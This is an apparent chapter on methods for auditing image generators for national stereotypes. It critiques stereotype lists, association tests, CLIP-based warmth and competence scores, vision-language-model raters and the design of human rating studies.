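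Nepal appears twice because SeeGULL contains both "Nepali" and "Nepalese". The two words mean the same thing, but the results for one suggest that Stable Diffusion strongly stereotypes people from Nepal, while the results for the other suggest that it does not. Each word had its own pictures and list of attributes, so it is unclear which caused the difference. A measure that gives such different results for the same people isn't reliable enough to rank countries. The tables also cover only 105 of the 135 groups because they leave out those with a single visual attribute.

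The threefold average is based on far more judgements and is much more reliable, but it describes a model from 2022. The researchers expected other generators to behave similarly and left that for later studies to test.

### Harmless and offensive stereotypes

A picture of a rich Norwegian and one of a dirty Ethiopian may both be stereotypical, but they do different amounts of harm, so SeeGULL also includes offensiveness ratings. Three North American annotators rated each of the 1,800 most widely used attributes from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), imagining it as a claim about most members of a group. "Rich" averaged −1, "poor" 2.3 and "terrorist" 4.

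For each nation, Jha and colleagues multiply the average likelihood of its stereotypes by the average rating of those that raters found in the pictures:

offensiveness = L(stereotypical) × average rating

They report the most offensive depictions for Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians, and the least offensive for Australians and Scandinavians, among others.

Averaging likelihood and offensiveness separately hides whether the offensive attributes are the common ones. Suppose a nation has a harmless attribute rated −1, which appears in 30% of judgements, and an offensive one rated 3, which appears in 2%. The average likelihood is 0.16 and the average rating is 1, so the score is 0.16. If the two percentages were swapped, the score would still be 0.16. Multiplying each rating by its own attribute's likelihood before averaging would give −0.12 in the first case and 0.44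 in the second.

The published ranking, which puts Jordan at the top, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Raters ticked stereotypical attributes for Jordanians only 2% of the time, so Jordan's score could be at most about 0.02 × 4, or 0.08. An attribute as offensive as "poor" at the average likelihood for Bangladeshis, 0.26, would give 0.60. The researchers normalised the scores before mapping them, which may explain the order, but an auditor should not treat Jordan's rank as established.

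### Stereotypical pull

Users can ask for something other than the stereotype, and a generator may ignore them. To measure this, Jha and colleagues made three sets of pictures for each group: a default set ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotypical set ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a non-stereotypical set ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They compared the sets by the average cosine similarity S of their CLIP vectors. The pull is:

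pull = S(default, stereotypical) − S(default, non-stereotypical)

A positive result means that the default pictures look more like the stereotype. This was so for 121 of the 135 groups, while chance alone would produce about half. The differences vary greatly in size, as some examples show:

| Group | S (default, stereotypical) | S (default, non-stereotypical) | Pull | S (stereotypical, non-stereotypical) |
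|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.9444 | 0.8129 | 0.1315 | 0.8355 |
| Swiss | 0.8826 | 0.8344 | 0.0482 | 0.8267 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.9503 | 0.9238 | 0.0265 | 0.9099 |
| North Korean | 0.9702 | 0.9680 | 0.0022 | 0.9560 |
| Japanese | 0.8820 | 0.9109 | −0.0289 | 0.8552 |

North Koreans count among the 121 although their pull is close to zero. The researchers conclude that the pull is stronger for groups from the global south, but by this formula it is five times as strong for Canadians as for Bangladeshis. Many poorer countries do have higher values in the last column. Stable Diffusion's pictures of Bangladeshis barely changed with the adjective, which is worth reporting but is a different fault from a strong pull.

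The choice of attributes also affects the result. The example of poor and rich Bangladeshis uses opposites, but in general the non-stereotypical attribute could be anything visual that the list doesn't link to the group. A word like "elephant" changes a picture more than "thin" does. If the non-stereotypical words happen to name larger objects, their pictures will be further from the default for that reason alone.

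### Errors and gaps in the list

Holtermann and colleagues later tested seven other generators by matching SeeGULL's visual stereotypes against written descriptions of the generated pictures. FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts, for instance, matched 61.9% of the Chinese terms.

Some of those terms are odd, however. After the researchers reduced the entries to single words, the Chinese list included "left", "girl", "tire", "china" and both "blonde" and "brunette". A description of almost any picture could contain "left". The Indian list had both "organized" and "unorganized", so pictures of tidy and untidy rooms could both count as stereotypes. The 26 Ethiopian terms included "malnourished", "undernourished", "underweight", "scrawny" and "thin". One thin person could match all five, which would make Ethiopians look more heavily stereotyped than a nation whose list has one word for each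 belief. An auditor should merge synonyms and delete the noise before counting matches.

Missing entries are harder to correct because they don't show up in the results. The only visual stereotype listed for Finns was "sauna", so a check against the list would miss the snowy forests that Holtermann and colleagues found with an open search for distinctive words. ViSAGe has one visual attribute for the Swiss, "rich". Urman and colleagues found chalets and fondue without a list, but they had to judge for themselves which words were stereotypes.

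Both datasets come with a warning against using them to certify a model as free of stereotypes. For example, a clean result for the Swiss would mean only that the people in the images did not look rich.

A list can also make an accurate picture look like a fault. "Brown" is on the list for Indians, so a generator that gives Indians realistic skin tones collects ticks for it. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, address this by subtracting the real-world share:

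stereotype score = max(0, share in the pictures − share in reality)

If 80% of generated Mexicans and 1% of real Mexicans wore a sombrero (both numbers are invented), the score would be 0.79. An attribute equally common in the pictures and in reality would score zero. The score counts only an excess in the direction of the stereotype. Generating too many female doctors, for example, would be a bias but not a stereotype, because doctors are stereotypically men.

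Dehdashtian and colleagues had a language model propose the attributes for each nationality. This avoids a fixed list but removes the annotators who confirmed that people hold the stereotypes. The method also needs a real-world figure for every attribute, and these figures are often missing for attributes that concern how people are portrayed. The newer generators they tested, such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, still often drew Iranians with beards, turbans and religious dress. Where these models showed fewer stereotypes, their images also varied less in the attributes being measured. Scores were worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet.

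### Starting from a scene

IMPLICIT-Bench, the collection of prompt triplets by Dai and colleagues, also starts with recorded stereotypes, taken from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both contain pairs of sentences written by people, one stereotypical and one contrasting. A language model turned each pair into a scene. For example, one neutral prompt asks for a person near a bowl of spaghetti in a cozy kitchen, and the two explicit prompts specify that the person is Italian or American.

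In the scenes that Dai and colleagues kept, Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype 52% of the time and its opposite 5%. A second judge, GPT-5.4, found 37% and 3.5%. These scenes were preselected as hard cases, so the percentages do not describe ordinary prompts. Before the selection, one of the judges found a lean toward the stereotype in about a third of the 4,705 candidates. With new random seeds, 61.2% of a sample of kept scenes still showed this lean, compared with 8.7% of rejected ones. The lean is therefore mostly real, though chance had inflated it.

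These triplets give a clearer test of pull than ViSAGe does, because a judge identifies the attribute in each picture. Pictures from prompts asking for the opposite of the stereotype still showed the stereotype 31% of the time when all three neutral pictures showed it, and 2.8% of the time when none of the neutral pictures did.

IMPLICIT-Bench also covers newer generators. A vision-language model rated the neutral pictures from 0 (no stereotype) to 5. The average scores were 3.49 for GPT Image 2, 3.39 for Qwen-Image, 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2. Nano Banana 2's place in this ranking is uncertain because it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession.

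The evidence on national stereotypes is weak. Nationality is hard to recognise in a picture, a problem ViSAGe avoids by naming the nationality in the prompt. Also, of the two judges used to select the 35 nationality scenes, one placed the neutral pictures closer to the stereotype on average, and the other placed them closer to its opposite.

Like StereoSet, IMPLICIT-Bench files some national stereotypes under race. One triplet contains a prompt for Eritrean people in "a simple economic portrait", then prompts for impoverished and wealthy Eritreans. This works better because the prompts name the group and viewers can judge the visible wealth. An auditor studying national stereotypes could collect such scenes from the whole benchmark instead of relying on the 35 labeled as nationality.

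### Lists and trait scales

Lists let raters record specific stereotypes that nobody would put on a general scale. For example, SeeGULL's attributes include "snake charmer". Warmth and competence scores would not show that an image contained a snake charmer or a sombrero, but raters with a list would tick the "snake charmer" attribute and draw a box around the snake.

Trait scales are better for impressions that have no single visible sign. Viewers form impressions of kindness and intelligence from pictures, although the annotators who excluded "kind" and "intelligent" were right that a picture cannot prove either trait. Those annotators judged the words without looking at any pictures. If a generator gave Romanians slumped shoulders and puzzled expressions, raters using a competence scale could record the difference from pictures of Germans, even if no entry for Romanians mentioned posture.

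Like the old checklist, a list of national stereotypes lacks a common scale. Mexicans are scored on sombreros and the Swiss on wealth, so a higher total for Mexicans may only reflect a longer or more visual list. Using both methods on the same pictures would help explain the scores. If "poor" is often ticked, for example, a low competence rating may reflect visible poverty.

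## Scoring warmth, competence and association by machine

Trait scales require human raters, who would have to judge 8,900 pictures in an audit of 50 nations with 178 pictures each. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute trait scores automatically. Some compare generated pictures with each other, some compare them with words for warmth and competence, and others have a vision-language model describe or rate them.

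### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test measures how strongly people link two groups with two opposite attributes, without asking them about it. In a version about nations, participants would see Italian names, German names, friendly words and unfriendly words one at a time and sort each with a left or right key. Italian names share a key with friendly words in one task, and German names do in the other. If participants are faster at the first task, the researcher infers that they link Italians more closely with friendliness. The score, D, is the difference in average response time between the two tasks, divided by how much the person's times vary.

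Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, report that responses within one session agree well, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 across 257 studies. Scores from the same person on two occasions correlate at only 0.50, which is enough to compare groups but too low to diagnose one person. Averaging eight tests per person raised the figure to 0.89 in one dataset, as the formula for alpha predicts (8 × 0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89).

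Psychologists have long argued about whether scores on the Implicit Association Test predict behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) gives an average correlation of 0.274 between the scores and behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions across 122 research reports. Ordinary questionnaires did better, at 0.361, although they predicted less well on socially sensitive topics. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) argues that the test mostly measures the same attitudes as a questionnaire, with more noise. He estimates that even a perfectly reliable version would explain about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what questionnaires explain.

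Supporters and critics of indirect measures have since run a joint study of 2,114 white Americans, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026). Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. The two sides now roughly agree on the size of the effect and mainly dispute whether it is large enough to matter.

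Researchers disagree about what a score of zero means on the Implicit Association Test. Greenwald and colleagues treat it as no preference. Critics calculated that the neutral point on the race version is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean the test overstates the share of people who prefer white people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues reply that the results of 36 studies fit a neutral zero almost exactly. Most machine scores have no comparable evidence about their zero point.

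### Replacing reaction times with pictures

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, adapted the test to image generators. To find out whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 links careers with men, they first generated neutral pictures with prompts about "a person focusing on" a career. They then replaced "person" with words for men or women and generated two more sets. CLIP turned all the pictures into vectors, and each neutral picture x received an association score:

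association(x) = average cos(x, male pictures) − average cos(x, female pictures)

Jha and colleagues' stereotypical pull is essentially the same calculation. Wang and colleagues went a step further and repeated it for prompts about family, so that they could compare the two concepts with an effect size:

d = (average association for careers − average association for family) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the association scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To see whether chance could explain a difference, the researchers randomly reshuffled the material between careers and family 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that gave a larger difference than the real one.

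They ran eight such tests, with ten images per prompt. A positive number in the table means the concept named first was closer to "pleasant" or "male".

| Concepts | Attributes | Difference | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.492 | < 0.001 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
| European / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
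| Light / dark skin | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.025 | −1.237 | 0.019 |
| Straight / gay | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.113 | 0.003 |
| Judaism / Christianity | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.003 | −0.099 | 0.442 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.019 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Careers / family | Male / female | 0.026 | 0.639 | < 0.001 |

Four of the eight differences are significant, and one of those is the opposite of the usual human bias, with dark skin closer to "pleasant". Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator has hostile biases between races, but the test with European and African American names does not support this.

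Effect sizes also need careful interpretation. The difference for flowers and insects is less than twice the difference for science and arts, yet its d is almost eight times as large. Dividing each difference by its d gives an s of about 0.02 for flowers and insects and 0.10 for science and arts. Pictures that are all alike make s small and d large. If a generator drew every Omani in the same robe and pose, even a slight lean towards the "unfriendly" pictures would give Oman a large effect size. An auditor should therefore publish the raw differences as well.

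Wang and colleagues also had three students look at 20 neutral pictures per concept and choose the closer attribute. The students' ranking of the eight concepts agreed moderately with the machine's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.55 (1 would mean the same order). The students chose "pleasant" for 90% of the pictures of musical instruments and 5% of those of weapons, but the difference was not significant in the machine test. They also saw a slightly larger gender gap between science and arts than between careers and family, while the machine test showed a clear gap only for careers and family. The published ratings cover none of the tests about race, skin tone, religion or sexuality, so they can't explain the reversed result for skin tone.

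The adaptation keeps the layout of the original test, but its vector distances measure how much pictures resemble each other, for whatever reason. If adding "pleasant" to a prompt makes Stable Diffusion brighten the light, every brightly lit picture will count as more pleasant. Psychologists time people's responses because people may hide an attitude or be unaware of it. That reason doesn't apply to a generator, which gives no self-report and whose pictures can be inspected directly. The human test's record of reliability and predictive validity doesn't carry over to the adaptation, so an auditor has to establish both again, starting by repeating the test on newly generated pictures.

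Some of the advice for the human test still applies. Greenwald and colleagues recommend that a test of stereotypes should not contrast a good attribute with a bad one, because it would then partly measure liking. "Friendly" against "unfriendly" and "capable" against "incapable" both break this rule. An auditor could instead contrast two favourable attributes, "friendly" and "capable", and test whether pictures of Italians are more associated with one and pictures of Germans with the other. Greenwald and colleagues also recommend test items that participants can sort easily. For pictures, this means checking, before computing any scores, that viewers can tell the friendly set from the capable set.

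Wang and colleagues also claim that the generator amplifies stereotypes already present in its text encoder. For "computer programmer", the association with men was −0.0039 when they compared the prompts with each other and 0.0186 when they compared the pictures. But similarities between texts may not vary over the same range as similarities between pictures, so the larger number alone doesn't show amplification.

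### A direction for warmth

CLIP can also compare a picture with words directly, which saves generating the extra sets of pictures. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, built such a score for INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark of disability stereotypes. They took texts with warm words, such as "trustworthy" and "friendly", and texts with cold ones, such as "selfish", and averaged the CLIP vectors of each set. The line from the cold average to the warm average gives a direction, and the score is how far the picture's vector points along it:

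direction = (warm average − cold average) / length of (warm average − cold average)

warmth score = picture · direction

They did the same for competence, with words such as "confident" and "smart" against "lazy" and "ignorant".

Suppose a picture of a Dutch person has a similarity of 0.24 to the warm average and 0.22 to the cold one, and the distance between the two averages is 0.4. The warmth score is (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.4, or 0.05. This score is meaningful only in comparison with others, because captions probably call people friendly more often than selfish, and CLIP may therefore place almost any portrait on the warm side. If the same generator's pictures of "a person" average 0.08, the Dutch picture looks colder than the default, even though its score is positive. The auditor also needs to know how much scores vary between pictures, since a gap of 0.03 could be large or trivial.

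*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses another baseline, comparing a caption's similarity to a set of faces with the similarities of the 10,000 most common English words. A score of 75% means the caption fits the faces better than three quarters of those words do. This percentage is easier to interpret than 0.05, but it still doesn't show whether people would agree.

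INCLUDE-BENCH contains 119,680 pictures from 17 generators, including Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. Its prompts describe people as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, or mention no impairment. Lichtenberg and colleagues cropped each picture to the person before analysing it, to reduce the background's influence. Pictures of disabled, impaired and mobility-impaired people, which mostly showed wheelchairs, had the lowest scores for warmth and competence. Prompts that gave these people something to do raised their competence scores the most.

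The low competence scores match surveys, but the low warmth scores do not. Fiske and colleagues' respondents placed disabled people among the warm but less competent groups. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that indirect measures of people's attitudes are more negative about disabled people on both dimensions, and conclude that the generators reflect real stereotypes. But this comparison can't test the warmth score, because a high score would have matched the surveys and a low one matches the indirect measures. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no people rated the pictures.

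A simpler explanation is that the two directions overlap. Warm words and competent words are both favourable, so a picture that CLIP connects with misfortune could lose points on both. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, correct for such an overlap when they score written descriptions, and the algebra would work equally well for pictures:

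corrected warmth = (w − d × c) / (1 − d²)

Here w and c are the uncorrected scores for warmth and competence, and d is the cosine similarity of the two directions. If w is 0.30, c is 0.50 and d is 0.6, the corrected warmth is (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.64, or zero, because all the apparent warmth came from the overlap with competence.

### Smiles, lighting and human judgement

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, studied what moves CLIP's scores. They took adjectives from both the stereotype content model and the ABC model and put them into templates such as "a photo of a friendly person". From each similarity they subtracted the similarity to the same template without the adjective:

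score = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The subtraction was necessary because even "a photo of a person" matched some groups better than others. Similarity was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men.

The researchers used 18,000 artificial faces. Each of 100 starting faces came in six versions, one for each combination of three races and two genders, and each version came in 30 variations of age, smile, lighting and head position. Because only one feature changed at a time, they could attribute a change in the score to that feature.

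Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Scores varied even more between different faces of the same race and gender. As a face went from a frown to a smile, its similarity to favourable adjectives rose and its similarity to unfavourable ones fell, so there is good reason to worry that a warmth scale scored with CLIP might end up measuring smiles. Smiling also affected competence scores, especially for Black women, whose faces scored lowest of any group when frowning and highest when smiling.

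Lighting acted differently, raising or lowering the scores for favourable and unfavourable adjectives together. Subtracting the scores for cold words from those for warm words, as INCLUDE-BENCH does, should cancel most of this shift, but subtracting the score for a neutral prompt does not. An auditor comparing a generator that favours dramatic lighting with one that favours daylight should therefore use words from both poles of each trait.

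Hausladen and colleagues compared their results with published studies of people and found only a partial match, for example on how perceived warmth changes with age. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They took 1,004 artificial faces, each rated on 34 attributes by at least 30 people, and used 43 CLIP models to score the faces on the same attributes. For most traits they subtracted the similarity to an opposite, such as "shy" for "outgoing". They avoided phrases like "not outgoing" because CLIP often ignores the word "not".

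The table gives the average rank correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings for traits close to the psychologists' scales. The columns show how many captioned pictures the models were trained on.

| Trait | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
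| Privileged | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

CLIP ranks faces by happiness much as people do, but it is a poor substitute for human raters on intelligence or trustworthiness and nearly useless on dominance. This is partly because people themselves disagree about these traits. The more consistently people rated an attribute, the more closely the models matched them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 across the three families of models. One exception is "white", for which the correlation with human ratings averaged zero in the models with the most data, far below what people's agreement about it would suggest.

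Individual models also differ a lot. Among those trained on 2 billion images, the average for "trustworthy" was 0.36, but the best reached 0.59. An auditor who picks a CLIP model without testing it could easily choose one that performs much worse than average.

### Descriptions and ratings from vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in words, so an auditor can apply the dictionaries that Nicolas and colleagues built for people's free answers. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, using sets of artificial pictures that show the same occupation and scene but people of different races and genders. They asked each model, for example, for five keywords that describe people like the person in the image. A program then counted the words for competence, incompetence, warmth and coldness in the answers.

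The model LLaVA-7B used more competence words for white men than for anyone else. White men appeared in 8% of the pictures but had the highest count in 29% of the sets. The model used 2.67 times as many competence words for pictures of white male engineers as for pictures of Black male engineers, and nearly twice as many for white male doctors as for white female doctors.

Choi and colleagues object that counting words ignores context. For example, a description that says someone "does not look confident" would add a point for competence. Asking for keywords, as Howard and colleagues did, avoids some of these errors because a list has few negations. Choi and colleagues instead turn the whole description into a vector and project it onto directions for warmth and competence, which they build from only the favourable words in Fiske and colleagues' questionnaire. Sentences about warmth and coldness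 often share vocabulary and subject matter, so a description of an unfriendly person could still score fairly high on warmth.

One study tested its scores on 18,360 pictures that varied in race, gender and colour, with white, red or blue versions of each scene. The vision-language models' descriptions varied with the colour as well as the person. An auditor who finds that Moroccans score higher on warmth than Norwegians should therefore check whether the generator uses redder tones for Morocco.

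A model can also answer the scale items itself. In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate photographs of 120 faces on 13 traits, from 1 to 7, using the instructions from an earlier study with people from 11 world regions. A principal component analysis, which summarises many ratings with a few dimensions, found two main dimensions in the models' ratings. One was valence, which includes trustworthiness and resembles warmth, and the other was dominance.

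The researchers compared these dimensions with the human ones using a congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity between two lists of trait weights. It was 0.97 or 0.98 for valence in every region, but only 0.65 to 0.79 for dominance, which they classify as "not similar". The coefficients are nearly identical for all three models, down to the second decimal, although the models' weights for trustworthiness and dominance differ. This is odd enough to justify repeating the analysis.

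Even a perfect coefficient would not show that a model rates faces as people do. If a model reversed every rating, giving a 7 where people gave a 1, the correlations between traits would stay the same, so the analysis would find the same dimensions. An auditor needs to correlate human and machine ratings of the same pictures for each trait, as Wolfe and colleagues did for CLIP.

Refusals can also distort the results. GPT-4 Vision declined to give keywords for more than 20% of the pictures of obese people, but for at most 2% of the pictures of old, young or skinny people. If a model refused more often for some nations, an average of the remaining ratings could be misleading.

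### The circularity objection

Howard and colleagues studied vision-language models and found that LLaVA preferred white men. If an auditor used LLaVA to score a generator's images, this preference would introduce error, because the auditor could mistake LLaVA's stereotype for the generator's.

The measuring model was often trained on much of the same data as the generator. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on part of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and many of the CLIP models that Wolfe and colleagues tested were trained on its English portion. Their results also show how hard it is to distinguish a good rater from a biased one. Trustworthiness isn't visible in a face, so the models that best matched human ratings of it had also best learned a human prejudice.

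In INCLUDE-BENCH, Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture fitted a prompt about disability, and the groups of pictures dominated by wheelchairs or blindfolds scored highest. Using that score to check whether a generator follows instructions would reward the stereotype, and might also reward traditional dress in pictures of a nation.

One can write the problem as a sum:

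difference in scores = difference in portrayal + difference in the rater's bias

If pictures of Italians score 0.06 and pictures of Germans 0.04, but CLIP adds 0.02 to any picture that looks Italian, the generator has portrayed the two nations equally. Comparing two generators on the same nation is safer, because the 0.02 is added to both sets of pictures and cancels out. But this works only if the bias is constant. Hausladen and colleagues found that a smile raised several scores more for Black women than for other groups, so a generator that draws more smiles could change the bias along with the portrayal.

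An auditor can estimate the bias with matched faces like theirs, which differ only in apparent group. Those faces cover three broad races, however, and matched Italian and German faces would be much harder to make because few people can tell the two nationalities apart by face alone.

That difficulty also provides some protection, because a model can apply a national stereotype only if it recognises the nation. In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, the judge rarely recognised both nationalities from the pictures. The auditor should therefore never tell the model which nation the prompt named, just as Jha and colleagues kept it from their human raters. Withholding the nation helps with plain portraits, but a flag or a pair of lederhosen reveals it.

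Repeating the measurement with a different model is a partial check. *Data Matters Most* compares CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective but different data. A larger image encoder reduced gender bias in CLIP but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP. A result that appears with both models is unlikely to be specific to one, but a stereotype that is common across the web could affect both.

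Calibrating the scores on human ratings is a stronger answer. Wolfe and colleagues took an image model that had learned from labelled photographs of objects instead of web captions, and fitted a direction for each trait to the human ratings of the 1,004 faces. They then projected generated pictures onto these directions. The scores still contain prejudices, but the auditor knows they are those of the people who rated the faces in an online survey, whereas an ordinary CLIP score does not reveal whose prejudices it contains.

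The method worked well for visible attributes. Wolfe and colleagues generated 25 pictures for each end of a trait and tested how well the direction separated the two sets. They reported an F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, and has a maximum of 1. For Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, it was 0.98 for "attractive" and 0.94 for "outdoors", but only 0.65 for "smart" and 0.12 for "trustworthy". A program that called every picture smart would score 0.67, so 0.65 is weak evidence that the direction works. The score for "trustworthy" is harder to interpret, because either the direction failed or the generator did not draw people who look trustworthy.

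Calibration also requires new human ratings of the audit's own pictures, and the saving depends on how well the machine agrees with people. If r is the correlation between human and machine ratings within a nation, and the machine scores a very large number of pictures, then survey statistics gives a simple rule:

pictures that people must rate = n × (1 − r²)

Suppose people would have to rate 178 pictures per nation without the machine. With the correlation of 0.88 that Wolfe and colleagues found for happiness, they need to rate only about 40. With the correlation of 0.36 for trustworthiness, they need to rate about 155.

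## Using human raters

An audit needs people to check the scoring even when software does most of it. The results depend on who the raters are, what the auditor tells them, whether they see the prompt and how the auditor combines their answers. Auditors have often made these choices for convenience. Fraser and colleagues, for example, labelled their own pictures, and ViSAGe had three raters per picture.

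### Rating without knowing the group

Psychologists already have a method, called reverse correlation, for estimating the face that someone imagines when thinking of a member of a group, such as a police officer. People then judge the resulting pictures without knowing which group they represent. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* to study how people in the United States picture immigrants.

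In the first phase, 217 students in California looked at 400 pairs of blurred faces. Every face was the same averaged photograph of white men under a layer of random visual noise, and the two faces in a pair had opposite noise patterns. From each pair, 107 students chose the face that looked more like an immigrant, and the other 110 chose the one that looked more like a natural-born citizen. The researchers averaged the noise from each student's choices and laid it over the original photograph, producing one face per student.

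In the second phase, 290 other people each rated 100 of these faces, chosen at random, without knowing which groups the students had in mind. Each person judged either competence, trustworthiness or apparent race. On a scale from 1 to 7, the immigrant faces averaged 4.16 for competence and the citizen faces 4.49. For trustworthiness, the averages were 3.52 and 3.81. Raters classified 57% of the immigrant faces and 68% of the citizen faces as white.

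An image audit can copy this design, replacing the students with the generator. If raters knew that a face stood for an immigrant, a low rating could reflect their opinion of immigrants rather than of the face. Having each rater judge only one trait also helps, because someone who has just rated a face as competent may feel bound to rate it as trustworthy too.

An auditor would share some of the study's limits and should avoid others. The differences it found are small, about a third of a point. In a follow-up, 225 students judged a drawn face just after one of the immigrant or citizen faces had flashed up, and they answered "more competent" 59% of the time after an immigrant face and 60% after a citizen face. All the faces also started from a white man's face, and the students who made them were mostly young women.

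Hutchings and colleagues did not test whether raters could guess the two groups. In a national audit, raters often could, since a flag or a sombrero reveals the prompt. The auditor can ask raters at the end which nation they thought they saw, then compare the scores of those who guessed correctly with the rest. If only those who guessed correctly rate the "Italian" pictures as warm, their ratings probably reflect their beliefs about Italians.

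### When raters need the prompt

Raters who don't see the prompt cannot spot some faults. In *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini produced a picture of a thatched hut when asked for Kampala, the capital of Uganda. A rater would have to know both the prompt and the city to recognize the mistake.

An auditor can collect both blind and informed judgements by revealing the prompt halfway through the survey. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this with pictures of 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries. Most were objects, buildings or festivals, and 50 were famous people. Three online workers, all nationals of the artefact's country, rated each picture. They first compared it with four real photographs without knowing what it was meant to show. They then learned the artefact's name and rated how likely they were to find such a thing in their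 country, and how offensive and stereotypical the picture was.

Workers in a pilot understood the word "stereotypical" so differently that Rege and colleagues added examples to the survey, such as an African city shown as a slum. The examples probably made the answers more consistent, but they may also have taught people to look for slums and overlook other clichés. The psychologists' scales have a practical advantage here because they use words such as "friendly" and "capable", which need less explanation.

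The written comments from this survey show why it is useful to ask raters to explain their scores. One picture was supposed to show a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, but showed only mountains and fjords. Two raters pointed out that the costume was missing, yet one gave the picture 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5. Rege and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the scale, but the wording could also explain it. The instructions asked how well the picture represented the costume, while the question asked whether the item in the picture could be found in the rater's country, and fjords can be found in Norway. Another rater called a picture of cowboy hats "pretty accurate" and gave it 1, presumably after reading the scale backwards. Averaging the scores doesn't fix a question that people understand in two ways, so the auditor should first test the question on a few raters and read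 their reasons.

### Raters judging their own country

Kiden and colleagues asked groups of people from eight countries to judge Gemini's pictures of their own country. Each group consisted of a member of the research team and two or three others, and judged 39 pictures of subjects such as breakfast, birthdays and families. Before looking at the pictures, they wrote down what they expected a good one to contain.

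The groups' answers differed widely. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their pictures demeaning, and Nigerian evaluators 3%. Swiss evaluators called every picture stereotypical and none demeaning, explaining that the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes to tourists. One Ugandan evaluator feared that the Ugandan pictures would keep tourists away.

Each group saw different pictures, so these percentages could differ because Ugandans are more easily offended than Nigerians or because Gemini drew Uganda worse. To separate the two explanations, Ugandan and Swiss raters would both have to judge both sets of pictures. That works for ratings of how friendly or capable people look, but a Swiss rater can hardly say whether a dress suits a birthday party in Kampala.

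Agreement within the groups is more informative, since those raters did see the same pictures. Kiden and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows the results for whether a picture was demeaning and the average over all seven questions.

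| Group | Demeaning | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Ireland | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Mexico | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Uganda | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| South Korea | −0.22 | 0.01 |

The Ugandan evaluators called most of the pictures demeaning but hardly agreed on which ones. The Swiss evaluators' perfect agreement score is an artefact, because they all answered "no" every time. Observed and expected disagreement are therefore both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Their unanimity is worth reporting, but it can't show that they would have recognised a demeaning picture.

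Some disagreements between evaluators are easy to explain. Gemini dressed a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking one, who knew the costume was foreign, rated it 1. Irish evaluators living abroad minded the many pints of Guinness in the pictures more than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard abroad.

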